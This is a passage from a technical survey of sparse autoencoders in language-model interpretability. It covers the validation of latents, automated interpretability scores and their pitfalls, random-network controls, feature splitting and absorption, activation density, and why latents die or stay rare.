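The team tested the Arabic latent's downstream effect in three ways. First, they calculated how it changes the logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. It most increased the logits of Arabic characters and pieces of them. Second, they ablated the latent by subtracting its contribution from the MLP activations and running the rest of the model. This made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens and better at predicting a full stop. Finally, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and pinned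 the latent at the highest value they had observed. The model then generated text that fitted the interpretation.

These checks are strong evidence because the autoencoder had no access to the model's predictions during training. Removing the latent that fires on Arabic script makes the model worse at predicting Arabic in particular, which would be unexplained if the latent fired merely because Arabic is a distinct part of the data.

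The team also checked that the latent was not just a single neuron. Its direction involves at least 27 neurons, and its three largest coefficients are negative. A very similar latent appeared when they repeated the work on a second transformer trained from a different random start.

### Ratings by people and by language models

Most properties are harder to detect with a program than Arabic script is. To test a broader sample, one member of Bricken's team rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored each one out of 14, based on how confident he was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text and the effects on the logits. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, with 0 meaning that he could not form a hypothesis.

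The rater saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when judged only by the passages that activate them most strongly. His interpretations fitted strong activations better than weak ones, as with the Arabic latent. He was the only rater and belonged to the team that built the method, but that does not easily explain such a large gap.

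Rating by hand is too slow for dictionaries with thousands or millions of latents, so researchers usually use automated interpretation, which Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons in 2023. One language model writes a description of the latent, and another (or the same one in a new session) uses the description to predict when the latent fires. Bricken and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude write a description from 49 examples. Claude then received only that description and 60 new passages of nine tokens each, and predicted how strongly the latent would fire on each token. The score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual activations.

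Latents scored significantly better than neurons. Claude also used the descriptions to judge whether a latent or neuron would make a given token more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, while random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

These scores depend heavily on the choice of test passages. Most latents in that dictionary fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so random text would contain almost no firings to predict. The team therefore included many passages where the latent fires. When they reweighted the results to match ordinary text, many latents' scores dropped to nearly zero, because for a latent that rare, even a small rate of false alarms outweighs what the description gets right.

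Newer protocols mostly use yes-or-no judgments. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini describes a neuron from the contexts in which it fires most strongly, then classifies 20 new examples, ten that make the neuron fire and ten that do not. Neurons from an ordinary dense model scored 0.565, barely better than guessing. SAEBench also scores a latent by the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025).

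When the examples on which a latent doesn't fire come from random text, a description can score well even if it is too broad. For example, "Arabic text" would score well for a latent that fires only on the Arabic word for "the". *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls such descriptions a systematic problem. In its example, a latent fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", but the description leaves out that condition. Its informal check found that about half of the descriptions were nearly perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the test harder by including passages on which the latent doesn't fire but another latent with a similar decoder direction does.

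The test items can also reveal the correct answer without the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a format called fuzzing, in which the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the description. On Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents, the software had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in the false examples and 1.9 in the true ones. A rule that only counts marked tokens, and is told how many the false examples have, reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

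The language models don't seem to have used this clue, since the score of the one Chen retested didn't change when the clue was removed. Chen also didn't find that the clue changed the ranking of latents. The descriptions are informative, too. On passages without such clues, a scorer's predictions had a mean correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it had the right description and 0.013 when it had another latent's. Because of the result, though, the absolute level of a score means little until someone has checked how well a rule that ignores the description would do on the same items.

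Some measures don't require a description of the latent. Sort, a test proposed in Anthropic's interpretability publication, the Transformer Circuits Thread, uses the passages on which a latent fires most strongly to predict which other passages will make it fire. For images, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a latent by how similar the images that activate it are to one another. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) instead compares which other latents fire on those images. Both image measures give higher scores to latents whose images resemble one another overall, so a latent for a property that occurs in very different scenes, such as the colour red, could score low despite having one meaning.

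Nearly all of these measures are based only on what makes a latent fire. *From Input to Output* (2026) also has a language model describe what the latent does to the output. A judge then rates from 1 to 5 how well this description fits the description of what makes the latent fire.

### Latents from random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an autoencoder trained on its activations should not find learned features. As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in their transformer and trained an autoencoder on the resulting network's activations. The random network's latents had a higher median score than the trained network's in the automated test of predicting activations.

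The random network's latents fell into two groups. Many fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", wherever it appeared. These latents are trivial to describe and predict, so they scored very well. The others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as some of the tokens in computer code, and scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons. When the team excluded the single-token latents, the trained network's latents scored higher than the random network's. They also did better in the human ratings and in the logit test, where the random network's latents were at chance.

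In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained TopK autoencoders, and scored 100 latents from each by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores from the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a further control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, which removed even the token's identity.

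On the smallest model, the random versions did score lower than the trained one. Heap and colleagues present this as agreeing with the earlier result on a one-layer transformer, where they say automated scores distinguished the trained network from the random one. But the appendix of Bricken's paper reports that the median activation score did not distinguish them, although the other tests did.

A random network can produce latents with clear meanings because its input already has structure. Suppose an activation is a sparse combination of token features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves the same few entries of z active, so an autoencoder can still find the features. Real transformers also contain non-linear steps, which this argument does not cover. In toy experiments,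 Heap's team found some evidence that random networks preserve this kind of structure and some that they add to it, but the team did not settle which matters more.

They looked for a difference that the scores missed by measuring the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which reflects how many distinct tokens it responds to. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in the random ones.

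The control shows that a high average score is poor evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model learned, and Chen cites a similar result for autoencoders whose own directions are random. The control does not show that the scores are wrong about monosemanticity, because a latent that fires only on "span" has a single meaning even in a random network. Nor does it affect the evidence for the Arabic latent, because that evidence includes what happens to the model's predictions when the latent is removed. Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing beyond what a random network would give.

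### How one latent splits into several

Automated scores are even less informative about sensitivity. In 2024, Anthropic tested three Claude 3 Sonnet latents that it had previously highlighted as representing brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions. It had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant each concept was to 160,000 snippets of text. The latents mostly stayed inactive even on snippets with high ratings. For example, the brain-science latent did not activate in a passage about why axons fail to grow through scar tissue.

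Other latents often fired where these did not, including one that responded to text very close to the word "brain". Several latents may therefore represent one concept together. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found the same with photographs of birds, where groups of latents matched labelled attributes better than any single latent did.

One cause is feature splitting, in which a general latent breaks up into several as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 latent in a dictionary of 512 latents, and it seemed to fire on all base64 text. They found three in a dictionary of 4,096 latents and many more in one of 16,384.

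Two of the three latents were easy to explain because one fired mostly on letters and the other mostly on digits. This distinction helps the model because the tokeniser merges consecutive digits into a single token, so a token made of digits can't be followed by one that starts with a digit. The digit latent therefore raises the logits of digits much less than the letter latent does.

The third latent responded strongly to the string "ICAgICAg", which is the base64 encoding of six spaces. The team then found that this latent fires on base64 that encodes ordinary text, while the strongest examples for the other two latents contained no such base64.

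Each of the three latents has a clear meaning, but none responds to all base64 text. Splitting therefore makes a latent look worse when the test is for a broader property than the latent represents. The team saw splitting as largely benign, with larger dictionaries adding detail to the summary a small one gives. However, one of their larger dictionaries split "the" into over a hundred latents that mainly responded to it in different contexts.

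In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) devised a way to count the latents that a property is split across. They train a classifier to detect the property from the single most useful latent, then from the best two, and so on. An extra latent counts as part of a split if it raises the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by more than 0.03. For words beginning with L, one autoencoder had a latent for the capital letter and another for the lower-case one, and the score jumped when the classifier could use both.

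### Absorption and the first-letter experiment

Feature absorption, such as when the latent for female words did not fire on "Lily", is harder to notice than splitting. Chanin and colleagues studied it in a larger language model using the first letter of a word, which is unambiguous.

In one experiment, researchers gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that asked for the first letter of a word. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the letter from the activation at that word, then looked for the latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe's direction. In one autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it.

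A different latent fired on "short", number 1085, which responds to variants of that word. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

To test whether the model used this, the team set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the logit of the correct letter fell relative to the other letters. Removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. They then took the "starts with S" component out of that latent's direction. Removing what was left of the latent no longer had a significant effect, so the part that mattered for spelling was the component it had absorbed.

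Someone who saw only the passages where latent 6510 fires would have no reason to suspect the gap. After a split, people can still discover the rule each part follows, but absorption leaves exceptions that follow no rule visible in the general latent's own examples.

Chanin's team took the words that the probe gets right and measured absorption as the share of them on which none of the general latents fire and one specific latent clearly carries the information instead. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and it was more common in wide dictionaries and at low L0. The measure probably understates absorption, because it leaves out cases where the general latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a later token.

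Changing L0 did not solve the problem, and no autoencoder matched the probe. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in autoencoders with low L0, and low precision and high recall in those with high L0. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to training objectives that are computed on each activation separately, and reports less of both after adding a term that rewards consistency across examples.

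### Measuring sensitivity without a concept list

The first-letter test works only for properties that someone has chosen in advance. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes a test that requires neither a chosen property nor a description of the latent. They showed a language model 15 passages on which a latent fires, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those made the latent fire.

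In an autoencoder with about a million latents, 1,347 of the latents tested had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor-quality passages did not explain these failures, since people judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from real examples, against 83% of those that did activate it. Sensitivity was almost uncorrelated with activation density (−0.06).

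Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million. It also fell with size in all seven designs that Tian and colleagues compared, including Matryoshka autoencoders. These averages include only latents that fired at least 15 times in two million tokens and still fired on shortened passages. In the million-latent dictionaries, 79% of latents did not meet these conditions.

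In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked whether latents that fired on a text also fired on paraphrases of it. In TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, latents that fired on more than half of activations nearly always fired on the paraphrases too. Latents that fired on 0.5% to 5% of activations did so only about 65% of the time in a small dictionary with k = 32, and 58.5% of the time in a larger one with k = 128.

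When the team varied dictionary size and k separately, dictionary size had almost no effect on the average sensitivity of these rarer latents, but raising k from 32 to 128 lowered it from 0.645 to 0.497. With a large k, many scores lie very close to TopK's cut-off, so a slight change in wording can push a latent's score below it.

This seems to conflict with Tian and colleagues, who found lower sensitivity in larger dictionaries and higher sensitivity at higher L0, but the studies measured different things. Tian and colleagues averaged over all the latents they could test, mostly in JumpReLU autoencoders, where one latent firing does not prevent another from firing. Huang and colleagues left out latents that fired on less than 0.5% of activations, and even the ones they call rare fire far more often than most latents in Bricken's dictionary. Within their setting, however, keeping the rarer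 latents reliable clearly conflicted with reducing reconstruction error. In the largest dictionary, the same increase in k that made those latents less reliable cut the error from 1.35 to 0.89.

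## What does activation density say about a latent?

A latent's activation density is the fraction of tokens on which its value is above zero, and it determines whether the latent counts as rare or common. Density is easy to measure because researchers don't need descriptions or raters. They run text through the model and the autoencoder and count how often each latent fires. Bricken and colleagues relied on density while tuning their autoencoders and called it "an extremely useful guide".

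### Why densities add up to L0

Imagine a table with one row per token and one column per latent, and a mark wherever a latent fires. The marks in one column, divided by the number of tokens, give that latent's density. All the marks in the table, divided by the number of tokens, give L0, the average number of latents that fire on a token. The densities of all m latents therefore sum to L0:

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ = L0

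The average density is L0/m. With 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64, it is 64/16,384, or 0.39%.

TopK and BatchTopK fix L0, and therefore the average density, before training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026), an autoencoder with 4,096 latents and k = 32 had an average density of 0.78%, which matches 32/4,096. This match confirms that the code works, but it would hold even if every latent were meaningless. Only the spread of densities around the average gives information about training.

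The average density also depends on the size of the dictionary. At an L0 of 64, a latent with a density of 0.1% activates less often than average in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, but about 16 times as often as average in a dictionary of a million.

When researchers know the true features, they can compute the same sum for them. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, whose probabilities of being present add up to 34. An autoencoder with one latent per feature, each firing exactly when its feature is present, would therefore have an L0 of 34.

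In some designs, a latent's density depends on what counts as firing. In a TopK autoencoder, a latent can have a positive score without being among the top k, so its density depends on whether researchers count before or after the top k are selected. With BatchTopK, the count also depends on how the tokens are batched. *MetaSAEs* (2026) avoids this by giving each latent its own threshold, set on 5 million tokens so that the latent fires about as often as it did under BatchTopK. It then measures density on 35 million tokens.

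### How much text an estimate needs

If a latent fires k times in N tokens, its estimated density is k/N. For a rare latent whose firings are independent, the typical error in k is about √k, so the relative error is about 1/√k, or 10% after 100 firings and 32% after 10. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which applies an autoencoder to a model of patients' disease histories, uses 100 activations as its cut-off for adequate support. Reaching 100 activations takes about 10,000 tokens for a latent that fires on 1% of tokens and about 100 million for one that fires once in a million.

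A latent that never fires in the sample may still fire elsewhere. If its true density is p, the chance of seeing no firings in N tokens is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−pN). This chance falls to 5% when pN is about 3, so if a latent never fires in N tokens, we can say with 95% confidence that its density is below about 3/N.

In the dictionary of 4,096 latents that Bricken's team studied most closely, 168 latents did not fire on any of 100 million tokens. For any one of them, this puts the density below about three in 100 million. A sample of one million tokens would give a much looser bound, since a latent with a density of one in a million has a 37% chance of not firing at all in a sample that size.

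These formulas understate the uncertainty in a density estimate because firings cluster. A latent for DNA sequences may fire dozens of times in one passage and not at all in the next thousand. A hundred firings from five passages estimate its density little better than five independent firings would. Sampling a few tokens from each of many passages reduces the clustering. Bricken's team sampled only ten tokens per passage for the 100 million tokens it used to display its latents.

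### Reading a density histogram

Densities in one dictionary can range from one token in ten million to more than one in ten. On an ordinary axis, nearly all latents would land in the first bar, so researchers plot densities on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step is a factor of ten. The height of a bar is the number of latents in that range, which says little about how much those latents do. Consider an invented dictionary of 10,020 latents:

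| Density | Number of latents | Contribution to L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 2,000 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 |
| 1 in 10 | 20 | 2 |

The first two groups contain 70% of the latents but account for 1% of all firings. The 20 latents in the last group account for 40% of firings, though they would barely show up in the histogram.

Dead latents have a density of zero, which has no logarithm, so the plotting code has to leave them off this axis or assign them a position. In a histogram from Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, they appear as a spike at 10⁻⁶·⁵, which a reader could mistake for a group of latents that activate very rarely.

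Bricken and colleagues used these histograms to check how many latents the autoencoder had recovered and how low their densities went. They hypothesised that language models have features with a wide range of densities, and that the rare ones are harder to learn because the training data contains fewer examples of them. A good autoencoder should therefore find many latents, including very rare ones. They kept finding more and rarer latents as they made their dictionaries larger, which suggested that they had not yet found all the features of even a one-layer transformer.

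The researchers had expected every latent to be either meaningful or dead, but many were neither. The activation density histogram for one of their runs has two peaks, near 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷. They called the latents around the first peak the high-density cluster, although these fire on only about one token in 100,000, and those around the second the ultralow-density cluster. They suspected that the high-density cluster might itself consist of two peaks, near 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. Almost all of its latents were interpretable, while almost none in the ultralow-density cluster were. The researchers described this as anecdotal and gave no counts.

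Counting only dead latents would have missed most of the unused capacity in the dictionary of 4,096 latents. The dictionary had 168 dead latents and 292 ultralow-density latents, and the team excluded both groups, 11% of the total, from its later analyses.

### Separating the groups when densities overlap

In small experiments, a density cut-off often separated the two clusters perfectly. The clusters overlapped in runs with many latents and a strong L1 penalty, so the team also computed each latent's encoder bias and the dot product of its encoder row with its decoder direction. On a plot of all three statistics, the high-density cluster was clearly separate.

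The dot product helps because it measures how a latent responds to its own direction. Suppose a latent has encoder row e, bias c and a decoder direction d of length 1, and that an activation, after subtraction of the decoder bias, is exactly a times d. The latent's score is

a(e · d) + c

To reconstruct the activation, the latent has to output a, which requires e · d to be near 1 and c to be small. If e · d is zero, the latent's score does not depend on how much of d is present. If e · d is negative, the latent is less likely to fire the more of d there is to reconstruct.

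In the plot from Bricken's team, the dot products of the high-density latents were concentrated near 1. The ultralow latents had strongly negative biases, and their dot products were spread widely and roughly symmetrically around zero. A commenter on Nanda's post made the same plot for his autoencoder and found similar dot products, but the ultralow latents' biases were no more negative than those of the other latents. The dot product therefore seems to be the more reliable of the two signs, though two autoencoders are weak evidence.

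### Thousands of latents with one encoder direction

Nanda trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on two billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 2,048 MLP neurons. None were completely dead, but about 60% had densities below 10⁻⁴ and formed a distinct peak. In the dictionary of 4,096 latents from Bricken's team, only 7% had ultralow densities. Nanda thought his simpler way of resetting rare latents during training might explain the difference.

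He could not interpret the ultralow latents, and they contributed little to the reconstruction. The autoencoder preserved 92% of the MLP layer's contribution to the model's predictions with them and 91% without them. A lack of examples does not easily explain why he could not interpret them. By the end of training, most of them fired three to ten times per 100,000 tokens, which gives thousands of examples of each in 100 million tokens. Of the first eight latents he checked outside the group, six seemed interpretable.

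The group's encoder rows pointed in nearly the same direction, with 97.5% having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average. One input made 95% of the group, over 9,000 latents, fire at once. A density histogram cannot show this overlap because it records only how often each latent fires, not on which tokens.

The decoder directions, in contrast, had little in common. When Nanda trained a second autoencoder from a different random start, its ultralow group had almost the same average encoder direction as the first, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. He found no meaning in this direction, which did not correspond to a few neurons, the average activation or unusually long activation vectors. He then trained an autoencoder whose weights he kept at right angles to this direction, and a new ultralow group formed around a different one.

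One bug may have affected these results, as Nanda noted. His code failed to keep the decoder directions at length 1.

### Are ultralow latents on their way to dying?

Bricken and colleagues thought the ultralow cluster was an artefact of training, not a property of the transformer. Nanda found it hard to see how an artefact could produce the same direction from two random starts. The commenter proposed that the ultralow latents are useless ones that training is gradually switching off, an explanation that accounts for both observations.

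When a latent that does not help the reconstruction fires, the L1 penalty pushes its encoder weights towards values that make it fire less. It fires least when its encoder row and bias make its pre-activation negative for nearly all model activations. If one encoder direction does this better than others, every useless latent will drift towards it. That direction depends on the distribution of model activations, so training from a different random initialization leads to the same one. If researchers prevent latents from using that direction, they can settle on the next best.

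The same account explains why these latents are hard to interpret, since training has selected their encoder directions to keep them from firing, not to respond to anything in particular. It also explains why their decoder directions are scattered. The decoder's gradient depends on how a latent interferes with useful ones in the rare cases when it fires, and this interference can differ from latent to latent.

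A latent's weights get a gradient only when it fires, so a dying latent changes more slowly as it fires less often. On this view, a density of one in a million shows only how close the latent was to dying when training stopped, and isn't a property of any feature. Consistent with this, Bricken's team found that longer training killed more of the ultralow-density latents.

Nanda found the argument persuasive, but one of his own observations does not fit it well. Late in training, after about 1.6 billion tokens, the densities of his ultralow latents began to rise. He had been resetting all latents below 10⁻⁵ every 120 million tokens, but this group drifted above the cut-off and was no longer reset. The commenter suggested testing the argument directly by exempting a random subset of rare latents from resetting and seeing whether their densities kept falling. The commenter also acknowledged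 that the latents might be useful collectively.

Not all sparse autoencoders have a large ultralow group. When Nanda used the same settings on a two-layer model, he got some completely dead latents but few ultralow ones, although he had also switched from the MLP's neurons to its output. No large group of latents near zero density is reported for the text-to-speech autoencoder or in *MetaSAEs*. These autoencoders limit L0 directly, which is consistent with the L1 penalty causing the ultralow group, but they differ from the 2023 autoencoders in many other ways.

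A milder shortage of firings still occurs without an L1 penalty. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the latents of OpenAI's public autoencoders from most to least dense. The densities closely followed a Zipf curve, where the latent of rank i has density proportional to 1/(i + β)^α. With Ayonrinde's fitted values for GPT-2-sized activations, α ≈ 1 and β ≈ 6.8, the 10,000th latent should fire about a tenth as often as the 1,000th.

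Beyond about rank 20,000, latents fired less often than the curve predicted. Ayonrinde calls a latent "dying" if it is among the rarest quarter and has less than 60% of its predicted density. He suggests that rare latents get fewer updates, become less useful, and so fire even less. This interpretation assumes that the curve shows how often these latents should fire. The curve fits the other latents well, but that does not prove the assumption.

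### Setting densities in advance

Training can leave latents with densities that reflect no feature, so some methods control density directly. Ayonrinde's Feature Choice autoencoder reverses TopK by having each latent keep a set number of its highest-scoring tokens in the batch. These numbers follow a Zipf curve across latents. MinFire, a gentler rule, reserves a place for each latent's strongest positive activation in the batch before filling the rest of the budget. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) tests it as a variant of BatchTopK. Both methods also keep latents from dying.

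Group Bias Adaptation, the method of Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, works through the encoder biases. Gradient descent trains the other weights on reconstruction error alone, with no sparsity penalty. Every 50 updates, a separate rule compares each latent's recent density with a target:

- If the density is above the target, the rule lowers the bias by 1% of the latent's highest recent score, but never below −1.
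- If the density is below one in a million, the rule raises the bias by 1% of the average highest score in the latent's group, but never above 0.
- Otherwise the bias stays as it is.

For example, if a latent has a target of 10%, fires on 15% of recent tokens and has a highest score of 0.5, its bias falls by 0.005. The target is closer to a ceiling than to a set point, since a latent's density can settle anywhere between one in a million and the target. The limit of −1 lets a few latents stay above the target, which leaves room for very common features.

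A single target would not suit both common and rare features, so the method divides the latents into groups with different targets. In experiments on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, Chen and colleagues used ten groups with targets from 10% down to 0.1%.

They also proved that a simplified version, with one group and a fixed bias, recovers every feature if the activations are sparse, non-negative mixtures of random directions, there are enough latents, and the features are similarly common and reasonably strong. For a feature present on a fraction f of tokens, the target must also be above f, roughly below √f, and below f times the number of dimensions. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a feature that occurs on one token in 10,000 needs a target between 0.01% and about 1%. So even in this ideal setting, a latent can match its feature's direction almost perfectly and still fire much more often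 than the feature occurs.

On artificial data with 4,096 features in 128 dimensions, three to each activation, the full Group Bias Adaptation method recovered nearly all the features. TopK did as well with a suitable k, but Group Bias Adaptation reached about the right number of active latents without having that number specified. Its settings strongly indicated the number, however, because each feature was present in about 0.07% of the activations and the groups' highest targets ranged from 0.01% to 0.1%.

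A smaller experiment with 128 known features, cited by Lamsiyah and colleagues, shows how much such a hint matters. The method recovered all of the features when its targets covered their true frequencies, and 3.9% when they did not. TopK was sensitive to its setting, recovering 98.4% of the features at k = 20 and 23.4% at k = 50.

Chen and colleagues call their method nearly tuning-free, based on results from Qwen, where changing the number of groups and the targets had little effect on reconstruction error and sparsity as long as the highest target was high enough. Both measures were about as good as TopK's. Qwen's true features are unknown, so this does not show that the settings have equally little effect on how well the method recovers them. The method's latents reappeared across random starts more often than TopK's, though an L1 autoencoder's reappeared even more often in three of four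 comparisons.

Grouping helped most when features differed in how common they were. In another artificial test, half the features were rarer than the rest. The single-target version recovered far fewer of these rarer features once they were less than 0.3 times as common as the others, while the grouped version still recovered a good portion when they were less than 0.1 times as common. Grouping had no clear advantage when features differed in strength instead.

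### What density leaves out

Density measures how often a latent fires, but not which tokens it fires on. In the data that Bricken's team used, a perfect detector of Arabic script would have a density of 0.13%, the same as a latent that fired on a random 0.13% of tokens.

A latent can have a healthy activation density and still be hard to interpret. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur et al., 2025) describes a dictionary of 16,384 latents trained on a model that writes chest X-ray reports. The team found enough activating examples to generate descriptions for 99.5% of the latents. When a language model used these descriptions to predict when the latents would fire, 46% of the latents scored below 0.5, the level the team gives for random guessing, and only 1.8% scored above 0.75. The descriptions may be partly at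 fault, because the model that wrote them was given only text, not the X-rays.

Density can still be related to interpretability, so it is important to control for it. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), on a model that predicts protein structures, compares latents that reappear in retraining with latents that do not. The researchers matched the two sets on density and found no difference in interpretability. However, the matching had drawn both sets from a high-density band where almost no latent had a clear meaning, so there was little difference to find. They then sampled latents by density band and concentrated on the lower band.

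Density also depends on the text used to measure it. The Arabic detector would fire on most tokens of an Arabic newspaper but might look dead on a sample of Python code. Labels such as "dead" and "ultralow" therefore describe how a latent behaves on a particular dataset, and densities from different datasets are not directly comparable.

Even on the same text, densities can change if the model does. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) works out the effect for activations that become more variable as a model trains repeatedly on its own output. If a score z follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the probability that its size exceeds a fixed threshold τ is

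P(|z| > τ) = 2Φ(−τ/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With τ = 3, this is 0.27% when s = 1 and 4.6% when s = 1.5. The density rises seventeenfold although the direction and the threshold are the same as before.

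## Why do some latents never fire, and how are they revived?

A latent learns only from the activations on which it fires. Suppose it has encoder row e, decoder direction d and value f, and let r = x − x̂ be the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The gradients of the reconstruction error for this activation are

for e: −2(d · r)(x − b) if the latent fires, and 0 if it does not

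for d: −2f r

If f is zero, both gradients are zero, and so is the gradient of an L1 penalty. A latent that is zero on every activation therefore cannot recover by itself.

A dead latent can still recover if other weights change. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguish two kinds of dead latent. The first kind has a negative score on every input, so the ReLU always sets it to zero. The second kind occurs in TopK autoencoders and has positive scores that are never among the k largest. Latents of the second kind often recover because the scores of the live latents above them fall during training. Recovery of the first kind depends on the shared bias b, which the autoencoder subtracts from every activation. When the researchers froze b in an experiment with synthetic data, these latents never recovered.

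### How long a latent must be silent

Nobody can test a latent on all possible text, so researchers count it as dead if it doesn't fire over a fixed window. Bricken and colleagues used 12,500 updates of 8,192 activations each, or about 102 million activations. A latent with a density of one in ten million would fire about ten times in that window, and its chance of never firing is about 1 in 28,000. Many of the ultralow-density latents therefore counted as alive.

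Gao and colleagues used a window of 10 million tokens. The same latent would fire once in that window on average and have a 37% chance of counting as dead. Both chances are higher in practice because firings cluster. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a window of 100 updates for GPT-2 and 1,000 for Mistral. The shares of dead latents reported in different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

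### Latents that are dead from the start

With identical settings, Simon and colleagues got almost no dead latents on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Within ESM3, another protein model, the share ranged from under 20% to over 80% depending on the layer. They traced most of the difference to the average activation, μ. Before training, when the biases are zero, a latent's score is

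e · x = e · μ + e · (x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. An encoder weight of 0.01 on that coordinate adds about 10 to a latent's score on every input, so the latent always fires. A weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10, so the latent never fires.

The team measures the problem by γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. If the scores vary roughly normally, the share of latents that are negative on all of 100,000 inputs is

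Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about one latent in 100,000 when γ = 1, 30% when γ = 8, and close to 50% when γ is very large. TopK adds the latents that never reach the top k. With k = 64 and 8,192 latents, the corresponding formula gives 97% when γ = 8. Real activations are less tidy, but across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents that were always negative and 0.89 with the share that TopK left dead.

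In principle, b can learn the average during training and remove the offset. In synthetic experiments with γ of 5 or less, b moved 99% of the way to the average within about 200,000 updates. With γ of 30 or more, b had moved only 50–70% of the way after two million updates, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

Starting b at the average, or at the geometric median, as Bricken's team did in 2023, is much quicker. This initialization reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 83% to almost none on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. According to Simon and colleagues, later work used this step inconsistently because nobody had explained when it matters.

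In a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of Evo1, a model of genomes, 73% of latents were dead at the start of training and about 58% were dead at the end. Four of the 4,096 principal components of Evo1's activations contain 99% of the variance, so only latents aligned with those four directions rank among the top k that are allowed to fire. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction eliminated the dead latents.

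### Latents that die during training

Initially active latents can die during training. Simon and colleagues name high learning rates and strong sparsity penalties as causes. One oversized update can push a latent below its threshold on every input, and its own gradient then can't revive it. Small batches increase this risk because their gradients are noisier.

A bad starting scale can also kill latents. Naihin and Stambler saw this with their cosine encoder, which has an adjustable scale for its scores. On an early layer of Mistral 7B, the initial scale was about ten times too large, and every latent died. On a late layer of Qwen3-8B, it was about six times too small, but the latents kept firing, so training could correct the scale.

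They also saw about 43,000 of 65,536 latents die within 500 updates in a version of the encoder where each latent separately learned how strongly to respond to the activation's length. Latents that happened to fire more often early on came to respond more strongly to long activations, which raised the BatchTopK cut-off for all the others. Giving the latents a shared base value, with a small adjustment for each one, reduced the final share of dead latents from 83% to 0.4%.

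Extra training objectives can also kill latents. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, trained an autoencoder with 8,192 latents on models that process both images and text. When they included a strong penalty for misaligned images and phrases from the start, 3,371 latents died. When they first trained the autoencoder fully on reconstruction alone, only 56 died.

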